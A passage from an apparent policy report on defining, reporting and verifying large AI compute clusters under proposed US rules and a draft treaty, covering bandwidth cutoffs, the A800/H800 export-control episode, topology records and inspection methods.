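A finance company may buy 120,000 accelerators without acquiring a cluster, because the chips aren't connected to each other when it buys them. The tenant who installs the network would be "developing" the cluster. If the finance company instead bought a working data hall from the tenant and leased it back, it would acquire a cluster even though it never operated one.

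Possessing something usually means controlling it, whether or not one owns it. A landlord controls the building, but the tenant normally controls the machines in a locked cage, so the landlord probably doesn't possess the cluster. A landlord that also installed the network for a tenant might be "developing" a cluster. A carrier that only sells the connection between two sites would probably fall outside the clause.

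Cloud customers are the hardest to classify. The 2023 order has a separate rule for foreign cloud customers, which suggests its drafters didn't think renting computing power was the same as possessing a cluster. But a customer with a long lease on every machine in a building, as Anthropic reportedly has at Colossus 1, has much more control than one who rents a few servers for an afternoon.

The clause also leaves a gap when two tenants join their machines with cross-connects. Each still possesses only its own half, so perhaps neither has to report. The department could argue that the tenants have become a single "company", which the proposal defines to include any "organized group of persons". That argument might work for tenants with a joint training agreement, but it would be weaker for tenants who only share a cable.

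The other gap concerns foreign companies. The proposal covers entities organized under U.S. law, including their foreign branches, and individuals located in the United States. A foreign company that rents a hall in Virginia without forming a U.S. subsidiary seems to fall outside that definition. If its landlord doesn't possess the machines, no one would have to report them.

### What each party can know

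| Party | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Power use, and where each cross-connect begins and ends | How many accelerators a tenant has, or how the tenant connects them |
| Tenant | Its own machines and network | What lies beyond the far end of a cross-connect |
| Carrier | The endpoints and capacity of the links it sells | Which machines use those links |
| Chip owner that leases out its chips | The number and type of chips | How the tenant connects them |
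| Cloud provider | The wiring of its fabric, its settings and each customer's usage | The details of a customer's work |
| Cloud customer | The machines it rents and its own partitions | Other customers' machines and the full physical network |

A colocation provider's records are useful but incomplete. When a tenant orders a cross-connect, Equinix records the cage, cabinet, patch panel, port and protocol type. If the connection fails, Equinix tests only the part between the two patch panels, according to its *Cross Connects FAQs*. Tenants can install their own cables inside private cages.

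Some cables may be missing from the landlord's records too. In a notice about integrating three Manila data centers into its operations, Equinix (2026) included a category for connections that appear in no order or contract. It also warned customers that its online portal would not show cabling it couldn't audit. Older or recently acquired buildings may have more of these gaps than new ones.

Cloud providers know more. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already have billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware, which is probably enough to tell large training runs from other work and estimate their size. Providers can't check details such as the training data without access to the customer's code and data. Cloud customers see much less of the system than providers do. NVIDIA lists other customers' machines and the management networks among the things a customer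 can't reach.

These limits are a serious problem for any rule that uses the words "transitively connected". Suppose that tenants X, Y and Z each have 40,000 H100s, and that a fast cross-connect joins X to Y. Together, X and Y are below the threshold. If Y then orders a fast cross-connect to Z, all three form one cluster of 120,000 accelerators under the physical test, even though X did nothing and may not know about the new cable. Requiring common control would solve this for unrelated tenants. Without that requirement, no tenant could work out the size of its own cluster.

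### Who should report

Making the landlord report has practical advantages because landlords are easy to find, stay in one place, and know which tenants have cables between them. Grid regulators have considered this approach. In April 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, proposed to register any large enough entity that uses power for computing or "hosts end users" who do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) sets out the criteria, which would have covered many colocation landlords.

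A landlord can measure a tenant's power far more easily than it can count the tenant's accelerators or check their network settings. To report a cluster, it would have to demand confidential details from its tenants, some of whom compete with each other. If a tenant rents from several landlords, none of them can count all of its machines.

The **equipment operator** knows the machines and the network best. In a colocation building this is usually the tenant, and in a cloud it is the provider. Heim and colleagues favor requiring compute providers to keep records, including AI companies that supply their own computing power. The main objection is that operators would be reporting on themselves. An operator that wants to stay below a threshold has a reason to describe its network as several small clusters, and the government would have no separate account to compare with the operator's. The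 operator also can't describe the network on the far side of a cross-connect.

**Joint duties** could combine what the two parties know. NERC moved in this direction in August, when it replaced its April proposal with separate registration for a site's owner and its operator (NERC, 2026). In *NERC Computational Load Standards*, Brinckman (2026) put the new threshold at 50 MW at a connection of at least 100 kilovolts and expected federal approval in early 2027.

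NERC defines the owner of a site as whoever "owns and maintains" it and the operator as whoever "operates" it. These definitions would need changes to work well for AI clusters. A colocation landlord could be both owner and operator, since it owns the building and runs the power and cooling. The tenants who operate the accelerators might then have no duty. A law on AI clusters should define the operator as whoever runs the machines rather than whoever runs the site.

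It could then require operators to report their accelerators, their port speeds and the identification number of every cross-connect they use, and require landlords to report which two tenants each cross-connect joins. The government could match the numbers, build the network graph and tell the operators which clusters they belong to. In the example with X, Y and Z, no tenant would need to see another's records. Each cross-connect would also appear in three reports, so a false or missing entry would be easier to notice.

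One drawback is that many landlords would have to file reports about tenants who turn out to be far below the threshold, unless the law exempted small buildings. The government would also hold a detailed map of the country's AI infrastructure, which spies and thieves would want. And if landlord and tenant were both responsible for the same information, each might assume that the other had reported it, or the government might penalize both for one mistake. NERC's drafters faced a similar problem with double penalties and planned to change two existing standards so that one lapse by a data center couldn't violate both an old rule and a new one.

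## Whether a bandwidth cutoff can be gamed

A company can keep its network under a bandwidth cutoff, and if the slow links run between large halls, this may cost it little or no training speed. Not all of this is evasion, though. A cutoff can fail in three ways, which call for different remedies:

- **Designing to the number.** A company openly builds links slower than the cutoff. The equipment really is different, and the company has obeyed the law.
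- **Splitting on paper.** The equipment stays the same, but the company describes it differently, for instance by assigning two connected halls to two subsidiaries.
- **Obsolescence.** Networks and training methods change until the number no longer separates AI clusters from other computers, even if nobody is trying to avoid the law.

### The A800 and H800

The best-documented case of designing to a bandwidth number involves chips. On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license for a chip that met both of these conditions:

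- Its total transfer rate to and from other chips, not counting working memory, was at least 600 GB/s. The total included both directions.
- Its arithmetic score was at least 4,800. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

NVIDIA's A100 transferred exactly 600 GB/s. A month after the export rule was announced, NVIDIA confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which transferred 400 GB/s. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. NVIDIA had known since late August that the government would restrict the A100, and had said the limits could affect about $400 million of sales in one quarter. It stressed that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, which mattered because the rule also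 covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate.

The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* put its transfer rate at about half the H100's. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model on H800s, gives the exact cut as 900 to 400 GB/s. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the H800's arithmetic score is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, more than three times the limit, so NVIDIA could sell it without a license only because of its transfer rate.

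On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that a new rule would drop "interconnect bandwidth" from the test, so lowering a chip's bandwidth would no longer exempt it (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The bureau cited public comments, recent technology and a review of how the first rule had affected national security. Its full notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that, according to a senior official, the change targeted the A800 and H800. NVIDIA listed both among the chips that now needed a license, in a securities filing reproduced in Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA's China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs*.

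| | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic score | At least 4,800 | At least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high score for the chip's area |
| Transfer rate | Also at least 600 GB/s | No condition |
| Data center chips just below the limits | No license under this test | Seller must notify the bureau, which may require a license |

The transfer-rate cutoff was in force for under 13 months, from October 21, 2022 to November 17, 2023. NVIDIA had complied with it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the chips as legally developed and notes that the bureau removed the parameter NVIDIA had designed around.

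#### Training on the slower chips

Engineers can adapt to a bandwidth limit, as DeepSeek did with the H800. The H800's NVLink carried 200 GB/s in each direction, about four times as much as the chip's network card, compared with nine times on an H100. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism during training, because it depends heavily on NVLink, and overlapped more of its communication with computation.

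DeepSeek also changed the model to limit each token to experts on at most four servers. Each token uses eight experts chosen from 256, which could otherwise be on eight different servers. A token's data crosses the scale-out network once for each server, and NVLink then copies it to the right chips inside. The limit therefore halved the maximum amount of data a token could send between servers.

These measures diverted up to 20 of each chip's processing units from training to communication. DeepSeek doesn't report how fast the same job would have run on H100s, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. The transfer limit made training harder, but DeepSeek still trained a large model on about two thousand chips.

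### From chips to clusters

The Commerce Department's proposed cluster clause has the same weakness as the 2022 chip rule, because it also requires two conditions. It covers only clusters with links above 300 Gbit/s and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A company can avoid the clause by staying below either threshold, and slowing some links is usually cheaper than giving up accelerators.

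The cluster clause is weaker than the chip rule in one respect. The chip rule added up all inputs and outputs, so NVIDIA had to reduce its chips' total bandwidth to comply. If officials check each cluster link separately, an operator can replace one fast link with several slower ones without losing any bandwidth.

A cluster is also easier to change later than a chip, because an operator can add fiber or faster optics to a hall at any time, while the A800's limit was permanent. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that an operator could buy a supercomputer and then quietly upgrade it past the limit. The bureau replied that it didn't expect sellers to get a signed statement from every computer user in China, only to consider the information they had. A registration law can do better by requiring operators themselves to report upgrades.

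The government's 2023 solution doesn't work well for clusters. The government could delete the transfer rate because it was already clear where a chip began and ended. In a cluster rule, bandwidth defines the boundary, so a drafter who deletes it must replace it with another criterion, such as site or owner.

### What it costs to stay below a cutoff

In the earlier job with a trillion parameters and two halls of 40,000 H100s, one hall takes 40 seconds per batch, and two well-connected halls take 20. The table uses the same assumption as before, that transfers can overlap two-thirds of the computation.

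| Operator's choice | Total bandwidth between halls | Time per standard batch |
|---|---|---|
| Six links of 200 Gbit/s | 1,200 Gbit/s | 20 s |
| Links totaling 300 Gbit/s | 300 Gbit/s | 60 s |
| The same links, with batches four times as large | 300 Gbit/s | 20 s, but the model may learn less from each token |
| Training in one hall only | None | 40 s |

If the 300 Gbit/s cutoff applies to each link, the operator can stay below it just by adding some cables and ports. If it applies to the total bandwidth between the two halls, the gradients take 53 seconds to cross, and training across both halls becomes slower than training in one. The operator could then use much larger batches, or give up joint training and take twice as long.

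Even the lower total could be enough for methods that exchange updates rarely. The earlier DiLoCo estimate for this job was about 20 Gbit/s, though it relies on results from much smaller models. Reinforcement learning would also lose little speed, because the two halls could share that work using an average of about 53 Gbit/s.

How hard it is to evade the cutoff depends heavily on how small the separate groups have to be. At a threshold of 10^20, each group can hold about 101,000 H100s, enough for many complete copies of a model, so only gradients need to cross between groups. At the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, each group has 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model needs almost seven times that for its parameters, gradients and the other data that training keeps for each parameter. An ordinary training job would therefore have to split the model across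 slow links, which takes far more communication.

Slowing every server in a hall would also be expensive. Suppose a server with eight accelerators had to stay within a total of 300 Gbit/s, or 37.5 Gbit/s per accelerator instead of 400. If a job had spent 10% of each step waiting for the network, its new step would take

0.9 + 0.1 × 400 ÷ 37.5 ≈ 1.97 times as long.

The real slowdown would probably be worse, because some communication that used to overlap with computation would no longer fit.

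Most companies wouldn't accept even a small slowdown just to avoid filling out a registration form. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, 80,000 of them cost about $3.8 million a day, so a 1% slowdown wastes about $38,000 a day. Companies have a stronger incentive to stay under the cutoff if registration also brings inspections, a license or limits on training. NVIDIA had a strong incentive because it would otherwise have lost sales.

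### MIRI's memory amendment

The draft treaty's low threshold makes secret training harder, but MIRI reported in April 2026 that its definition left a practical gap. An evader could still train on many small groups of chips, each below the threshold and joined by slow links, because the ban on such joint training is hard to enforce.

The amendment adds a limit on memory. A cluster now counts if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing capacity is below the threshold. The 25 Gbit/s cutoff stays the same. Memory matters because chips with similar computing power can have very different amounts of it, and a group with less memory can hold less of a model.

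MIRI estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and forces an evader to use five times as many groups. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extends published experiments to untested scales. MIRI writes that the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole", which seems too strong for a change that makes evasion more expensive rather than impossible. MIRI's plan also relies on chip tracking, whistleblower protection and site inspections.

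The memory limit will cover some ordinary owners of small systems whose chips have a lot of memory. It would do little for a law with a threshold of 10^20, because one hall of 40,000 H100s has 3.2 million GB of memory, 2,500 times the treaty's limit. Memory therefore doesn't restrict how the owner could divide a large job between halls.

### How a cutoff becomes obsolete

MIRI placed its 25 Gbit/s cutoff in the gap between ordinary internet connections and AI networks. That gap is now shrinking from both sides.

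Ordinary connections are getting faster. DeepSeek's servers each have a separate 400 Gbit/s card just for storage, which already exceeds the Commerce Department's proposed cutoff. The treaty's lower number may become outdated in the same way. Suppose the fastest common office connection is 10 Gbit/s and doubles every three years. It would pass 25 Gbit/s after

3 × log₂(25 ÷ 10) ≈ 4 years.

Some training methods need less bandwidth. Google's 12-billion-parameter test of Decoupled DiLoCo used links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s between regions, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that each exchange could fit within one computing step, so the accelerators didn't have to wait for it.

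Researchers are still reducing the need for communication. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require sites to bring all their copies of the model into exact agreement at once. The accelerators spend less time waiting, and the method tolerates failed exchanges better. However, letting the copies differ can make training less stable, so the version with more blocking exchanges is steadier but uses the accelerators less fully.

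These trends make it hard to correct a cutoff by moving it. Raising it excludes more low-bandwidth training, while lowering it includes more ordinary networks. Conventional training complicates this further because it needs *more* bandwidth as accelerators get faster.

The spread of multi-plane networks will also make link-by-link cutoffs less useful. DeepSeek recommends connecting each network card to several planes, and notes that NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 supports four. Under the proposed cutoff, an operator that follows this advice for good engineering reasons looks the same as one trying to avoid the law.

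### Possible remedies

#### Total rates

Measuring the total rate between two groups would stop operators from avoiding a cutoff by dividing links, and it would treat network planes correctly. A cluster law could borrow wording from the 2022 chip rule, which covered the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs". One commenter still asked how to calculate that rate, so the law should give a worked example and specify whether the cutoff counts one direction or both. The chip rule's 600 GB/s counts both, so it equals 2,400 Gbit/s in each direction.

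A cutoff on total bandwidth would also have to be higher. Two ordinary cloud buildings with eight 100 Gbit/s links between them have a total of 800 Gbit/s, so a total cutoff of 300 Gbit/s would count them as one cluster. A cutoff near 1 Tbit/s would keep them separate but still count two halls as one cluster if the bandwidth between them was enough for the trillion-parameter job. Operators would need a complete list of links to calculate the total, which is a modest burden for a company that already manages its network with software but a larger one for a company with old or poorly documented buildings.

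#### Installed capacity

Counting installed capacity would prevent a company from changing its cluster's legal size by changing a setting. The 2022 chip rule counted capacity this way, using the words "have or are programmable to have". It also required sellers to use the highest transfer rate in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so no one had to measure it.

Counting ports at the highest speed they can reach would mainly burden data center operators that buy equipment with room to grow. A company might run two 800 Gbit/s ports at 100 Gbit/s for years because its storage traffic needs no more. It would have to count the ports at 800 Gbit/s or install optics that can't reach that speed.

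This rule would not stop a company from buying slower equipment, as NVIDIA's customers did with the A800. Drafters could reasonably accept that if the slower links prevented the halls from sharing a job. But the cutoff may be too high to prevent this, or the engineers may be skilled enough to share a job over the slower links anyway.

#### Common control and joint use

A common-control clause deals with clusters that are split only on paper, among entities under the same control. The U.S. government added something similar to its chip export rules in 2023, after reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. The new rule required a license for sales anywhere in the world to any buyer whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo.

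A clause in a cluster law that treated affiliated companies as one owner would combine two connected halls even if different subsidiaries owned them. Most operators know their parent company and affiliates, so the burden would be small. Joint ventures and investment funds would need clearer instructions, because several companies may share control of one site. The clause would not affect halls that the owner had separated with slow links, unless the law dropped the bandwidth condition for halls with the same owner.

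A joint-use clause would cover those halls if they trained a model together, and it would remain useful as methods like DiLoCo improve. Operators would have to keep records of which machines worked on each job. A law could spare ordinary users by requiring these records only for training runs above a size such as 10^25 operations. Officials would still need some way to check the records.

#### Anti-avoidance wording

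An anti-avoidance clause lets officials disregard an arrangement that meets the letter of a rule but defeats its aim. For clusters, it might read: "Groups of machines count as one cluster if a main purpose of separating them was to stay below the threshold, and their operator could reconnect them within 90 days." This would cover a company that divided a fast connection into slow ones just before a reporting date, but not one that isolated a hall to protect a customer's secret data.

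Purpose is hard to prove, and companies often have several. An operator that uses network planes might want resilience and also welcome a lower speed for legal purposes. Honest companies would have to document why they chose each network design, and officials would have to read those documents and decide which reason mattered most. A purpose test would have caught the A800, which NVIDIA plainly designed to be below the limit. But if staying below the limit is itself suspicious, companies can't rely on the limit.

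The 2022 chip rule controlled any general-purpose computer that contained at least one restricted chip. A commenter asked the bureau to exempt these computers unless they were built to evade the license requirement. The bureau declined because it wanted to keep people from evading the rule by putting chips inside larger products. A rule that ignores purpose is easier to enforce than one that depends on it, but it covers more innocent cases.

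The export rules contain two other tools that need less guesswork about motives. One is an individual notice, which the 2022 supercomputer rule let the bureau use to tell a particular company that a sale required a license because of an unacceptable risk. A cluster law could similarly let officials order an operator to count certain halls together from the date of the notice. This would burden few companies, and they would know exactly what to do. But officials could use the power only if they already knew about the halls, and operators would need a right of appeal.

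The other tool is a reporting band below the main threshold. The 2023 rule required sellers to notify the bureau before exporting certain less powerful chips to China, and gave officials 25 days to object. Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes this as a "gray zone" for chips that are within the limits but may defeat the rule's original intention. A cluster law could require a short report from anyone with at least a third of the threshold, or about 34,000 H100s. Each 40,000-chip hall in the earlier example would then appear in the register, even if its connections to the others were slow. The drawback is that more companies would have to file, including some with only one hall.

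#### Scheduled updates

An agency could review the cutoff every year or two and change it by regulation, without a new statute. The bureau promised to regularly review its chip rules, including numbers that might need to change over time. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) described the 2023 revision as a warning to chip designers that "the rules will catch up". The same expectation could discourage operators from building a network around a cutoff, since they would have to work within its limits for years but might lose the legal benefit at the next update.

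Frequent changes are a burden, though. The bureau received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, and some complained that only a few specialists could understand it and that compliance costs would rise sharply. The 2023 revision introduced mistakes. In one reply to a comment, the bureau wrote that it had kept the transfer rate, although the revised test no longer included one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors in the 2023 rules less than six months after publication.

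A registration law could give operators more time than the chip rules did. The bureau allowed 30 days before most of its 2023 changes took effect and argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Stockpiling matters much less when companies must report equipment they may lawfully own. With six months' notice, operators could recount their links, and a company whose halls became one cluster under the new cutoff would only have to file a new report, not rebuild its network.

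## What operators can document and others can check

Every version of the network test starts from a list of links, and often only the operator has one. Most of the information is already in the files and software that engineers use to build and repair the network. The operator can combine it into a *topology record* that lists which ports, switches and machines are connected, and at what speed. A good record can show that two halls are connected, but the lack of a recorded link is much weaker evidence that they aren't.

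### Records operators already keep

Before construction, engineers write a cabling plan and a port map, which lists the two ports each cable joins. Juniper's (2025) sample AI data center design includes more than 30 pages of connectivity details and also covers software that configures the switches automatically. An operator that works this way has most of a topology record before the first job runs.

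Once the network is running, the equipment produces more records. Neighboring Ethernet devices can use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol standard to send each other their names and port numbers, commonly every 30 seconds. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager must map the working switches and ports before it can route any data.

| Record | What it can establish | How current it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
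| Equipment list | Which machines, switches and optics the operator has | Last delivery or audit | All connections |
| Cabling plan and port map | Which ports the engineers meant to connect | Last edit | Installation mistakes and later changes |
| Switch configuration | Which ports are on, and at what speed | Moment of export | What is at the far end of each cable |
| Neighbor discovery | Which device is at the far end of a working link | Usually within minutes | Links that are off, and devices that make no announcements |
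| InfiniBand subnet map | The working switches and links in one InfiniBand network | Usually within minutes | Ethernet, NVLink and any separate InfiniBand network |
| Traffic counters | How much data crossed each port | Often 15 to 60 seconds | What an idle link could carry, and which job sent the data |

These records are most useful together. If a link is in the port map but not in the neighbor data, it may be broken or may never have been installed. If it is only in the neighbor data, someone has added a cable without documenting it.

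A switch or network card receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. No single device therefore has information about the whole network. Management software can combine the information from many devices, but each manufacturer has its own software. NVIDIA's UFM covers the network, for example, while AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* describes separate software that monitors the switches in a rack of 72 AMD accelerators. An operator with both kinds of equipment would have to merge the results.

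Traffic counters are the weakest evidence of where a cluster ends. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of jobs on an Ethernet-based AI cluster, describes one job that ran across two groups of machines when counters were available for only one group. During a second job, traffic from a third job in the same group inflated the readings. The counters also averaged traffic over 60 seconds, which hides the short bursts typical of training. Heavy traffic between two halls therefore shows that a link is in use, but not that the halls are training a model together.

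### From a port table to an answer

Suppose halls A and B have 60,000 H100s each, so only the two together exceed 10^20 operations per second. Inside each hall, every machine can reach the spine and storage switches at well above 300 Gbit/s, the cutoff in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The port table lists these links out of the halls, with speeds in Gbit/s:

| Link | From | To | Highest speed | Configured speed | Status |
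|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spine A, port 61 | Router, port 1 | 400 | 400 | On |
| 2 | Spine A, port 62 | Router, port 2 | 400 | 400 | On |
| 3 | Router, port 3 | Spine B, port 61 | 400 | 200 | On |
| 4 | Router, port 4 | Spine B, port 62 | 400 | 200 | On |
| 5 | Storage A, port 64 | Storage B, port 64 | 400 | 100 | On |
| 6 | Spine A, port 63 | Patch panel, socket 17 | 400 | 400 | Off |

The links inside each hall easily pass the cutoff, so the graph needs only three dots, for hall A, hall B and the router. Links 1 and 2 join A to the router, links 3 and 4 join the router to B, and link 5 joins A directly to B. We can't draw link 6 because the table doesn't show where it leads after the patch panel.

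| What the law measures | Result | Clusters | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each link at its configured speed | Links 3, 4 and 5 fall below 300, which cuts off hall B | 2 | No |
| Configured speeds added together | The smallest cut is 200 + 200 + 100 = 500 | 1 | Yes |
| Each link at its highest speed | Links 1 to 5 all pass at 400 | 1 | Yes |

Exempting the storage link would not change any of these answers, because the smallest cut would fall to 400 Gbit/s, which is still above the cutoff.

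At 500 Gbit/s, the halls could not usefully share the trillion-parameter job from the earlier examples. Sending the gradients between them would take 32 seconds, while one hall of this size could process the whole batch alone in about 27 seconds. Once the law specifies what to measure, the port table is enough to determine whether two halls legally count as one cluster, but they may count as one even when either hall would train faster alone.

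Link 6 could change the first answer. If socket 17 leads to hall B, the operator could install an optic there and turn on the port. The halls would then have a direct 400 Gbit/s link and count as one cluster under all three measures.

### Links that nobody listed

A port table can describe every listed link accurately and still omit others. The listed links are fairly easy to check. The records of the devices at both ends should match, and an inspector can ask the operator to turn off the port at one end, then check that the port at the other end loses its signal.

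The inspector doesn't have to check every entry. If a fraction p of the entries are false, a random sample of k entries will include at least one false entry with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same calculation to spot checks of recorded traffic.

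This method can't find a link that is missing from the list, so the inspector would have to sample ports instead. Suppose the two halls have 100,000 switch ports in total, and the operator has hidden five links of 400 Gbit/s. Those links provide 2 Tbit/s, enough for the trillion-parameter job, and use only ten ports. Examining 1,000 random ports would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the inspector would need to examine about 26,000.

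Even that calculation assumes the hidden cables end at switches the inspector knows about. An unlisted switch could connect the halls, and so could ordinary servers with network cards connected to both. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. In this example, two servers would be enough if each had four 400 Gbit/s ports connected to each hall.

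Cables between buildings often contain many more fibers than the operator needs at first, because digging a second trench is expensive. An unused fiber doesn't appear in neighbor discovery or traffic counters, but it can become a fast link as soon as someone installs optics at both ends. Software can also change the topology by splitting a port, moving machines to another partition or reconfiguring an optical switch. Even a perfect inspection therefore describes the network only on the day of the visit, and inspectors need a trustworthy log from the operator to know what changed afterward.

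Checking a proposed boundary is much easier if cables can cross it in only a few places. Fiber enters most buildings through a limited number of ducts, so an inspector may be able to account for every strand at the outside wall without examining every port inside. This method is harder to apply between two halls in the same building because they often share cable trays, ceilings and network rooms.

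### What a workable filing would contain

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal does not require a topology record. The Federal Register notice lists four topics for follow-up questions: training activities and their security, ownership and protection of model weights, results of safety tests, and other information about safety or national security. The list is not exhaustive, so the department could have asked a company for a port map, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The Defense Production Act also lets the president inspect companies' premises and require companies to keep records.

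A useful filing could be short. It would need:

- **Groups of machines:** the number and type of accelerators in each hall or building.
- **Connections between groups:** the cut bandwidth at configured speeds and at the highest speeds the equipment supports, with the number of links and the networks they belong to.
- **Links that leave the operator's space:** the identification number that the landlord or carrier uses for each one.
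- **Spare capacity:** unused fibers between groups, and the ports that could use them.
- **Method:** the date, the software that produced the figures, and whether the speeds count one direction or both.

For halls A and B, the filing would show 60,000 H100s each, a cut bandwidth of 500 Gbit/s as configured and 1,200 Gbit/s at the highest speeds, and one unused connection with an unknown destination. Officials applying a test to each link separately would also need the speed of every link between the halls, which would add only a few rows.

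The operator could keep the full port table on site and file only its *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. An inspector who later asked for the table could tell from the hash whether the operator had altered it since the filing date. The hash wouldn't show whether the original table was accurate.

#### How often to update it

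The full port table may change every day as staff replace failed optics and servers, but the totals between halls change far less often. The proposal's quarterly schedule would probably be enough for a summary, with an extra notice before any change that would raise the bandwidth between two groups above the cutoff. An operator can change a partition in about a minute, so the filing should cover every connection the operator could enable without buying equipment.

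The department estimated that its reporting rule would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, and with 15 the average would be about 330 hours each. Exporting a topology from management software would fit easily within that time, but checking 100,000 links by hand, at one minute per link, would take almost 1,700 hours.

#### Secrets and security

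A port map can reveal how a company divides its training jobs, which suppliers it uses and, from the spare capacity, where it plans to expand. It could also help a saboteur find the few cables whose loss would separate two halls, or a spy choose where to intercept traffic. In its Federal Register notice, the department calls the information it would collect "extremely sensitive" and promises to keep it confidential. But companies would have sent their quarterly notifications by email, which would be a poor way to submit a detailed network map.

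Totals for the links between halls reveal less than port maps, especially if they omit device names, network addresses and exact cable routes. Some risk remains, because a register covering every large operator would still show where the country's AI capacity is concentrated. But a government that only wants to apply a cluster threshold has little reason to hold every port map in one database.

### Outside checks

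Most research on checking AI hardware concerns treaties between rival states, which might try hard to deceive each other. A domestic registration law could use simpler versions of the same methods, because a company that breaks the law faces penalties and is usually less able than a state to hide the violation.

#### Inspections

Inspectors could compare the port table with the cables and account for every fiber at the wall. A clip-on detector can show whether a fiber carries light, and a reflectometer can measure the length of an unused fiber by sending a pulse into it and timing the reflections. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and six include challenge inspections, which can take place at short notice.

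The most detailed plan for physical monitoring is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI. It calls for continuous monitoring of the people who enter a data center, the devices they handle, the outside perimeter and the cabling of the inspectors' own equipment. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio signals and sound. Inspectors would examine other parts at random, including seals and the components that control how data moves. The design puts physical security first because other monitoring devices are of little use if someone can run a cable around them. Cankaya asks outside experts to find mistakes in the draft and describes its analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped.

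Getting information from staff may be easier than inspecting cables. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs and staff interviews as relatively simple methods with precedents, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret link between two halls would probably involve at least the technicians who installed it and the engineers who configured it.

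All of this applies only to buildings officials know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 MW, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Halls A and B, at about 60 MW each, would be easy to find, but a satellite image taken after construction wouldn't show a buried cable between them.

#### Power measurements

A power meter can help detect training without relying on the operator's network records. Synchronous training repeats the same cycle at every step, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations with no attempt at concealment, the software detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. This required at least two meter readings per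 second.

The only one of eight evasion strategies that worked was to vary the amount of work in each training step drastically. At best, this hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still detected at least 87% of such runs over a day. The strategy also required 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result in small-scale training.

These results are promising for checking a claim that a hall is used only to answer users' requests. They don't show which halls are being used together. Two halls training one model in step should draw power in matching rhythms, so officials could perhaps compare meters at both, but the published results come from simulations of a single facility.

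#### Physical limits on bandwidth

Officials could also require a device that limits how much data a group of accelerators can exchange with anything outside the group. A company might accept this to show that a hall runs only finished models. The inspector would then need to check the limiter and confirm that data has no other path in or out, but would not need to check every switch setting inside the group.

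Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two accelerators each and a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link between them. Their software read the network counters every 15 seconds and raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, with an exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of about 0.15–0.2 GB/s |
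| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.0007 GB/s |
| Text generation | About 0.00001 GB/s |

A limit of 0.001 GB/s, or 8 Mbit/s, allowed all the inference tested but made conventional training impractically slow. DiLoCo cut the total data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still noticeable. An operator could try to fit those bursts between the 15-second readings, so the system also raised an alert when traffic reached 2 GB in an hour. At 2 GB an hour, one uncompressed exchange for the test's 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take eight hours.

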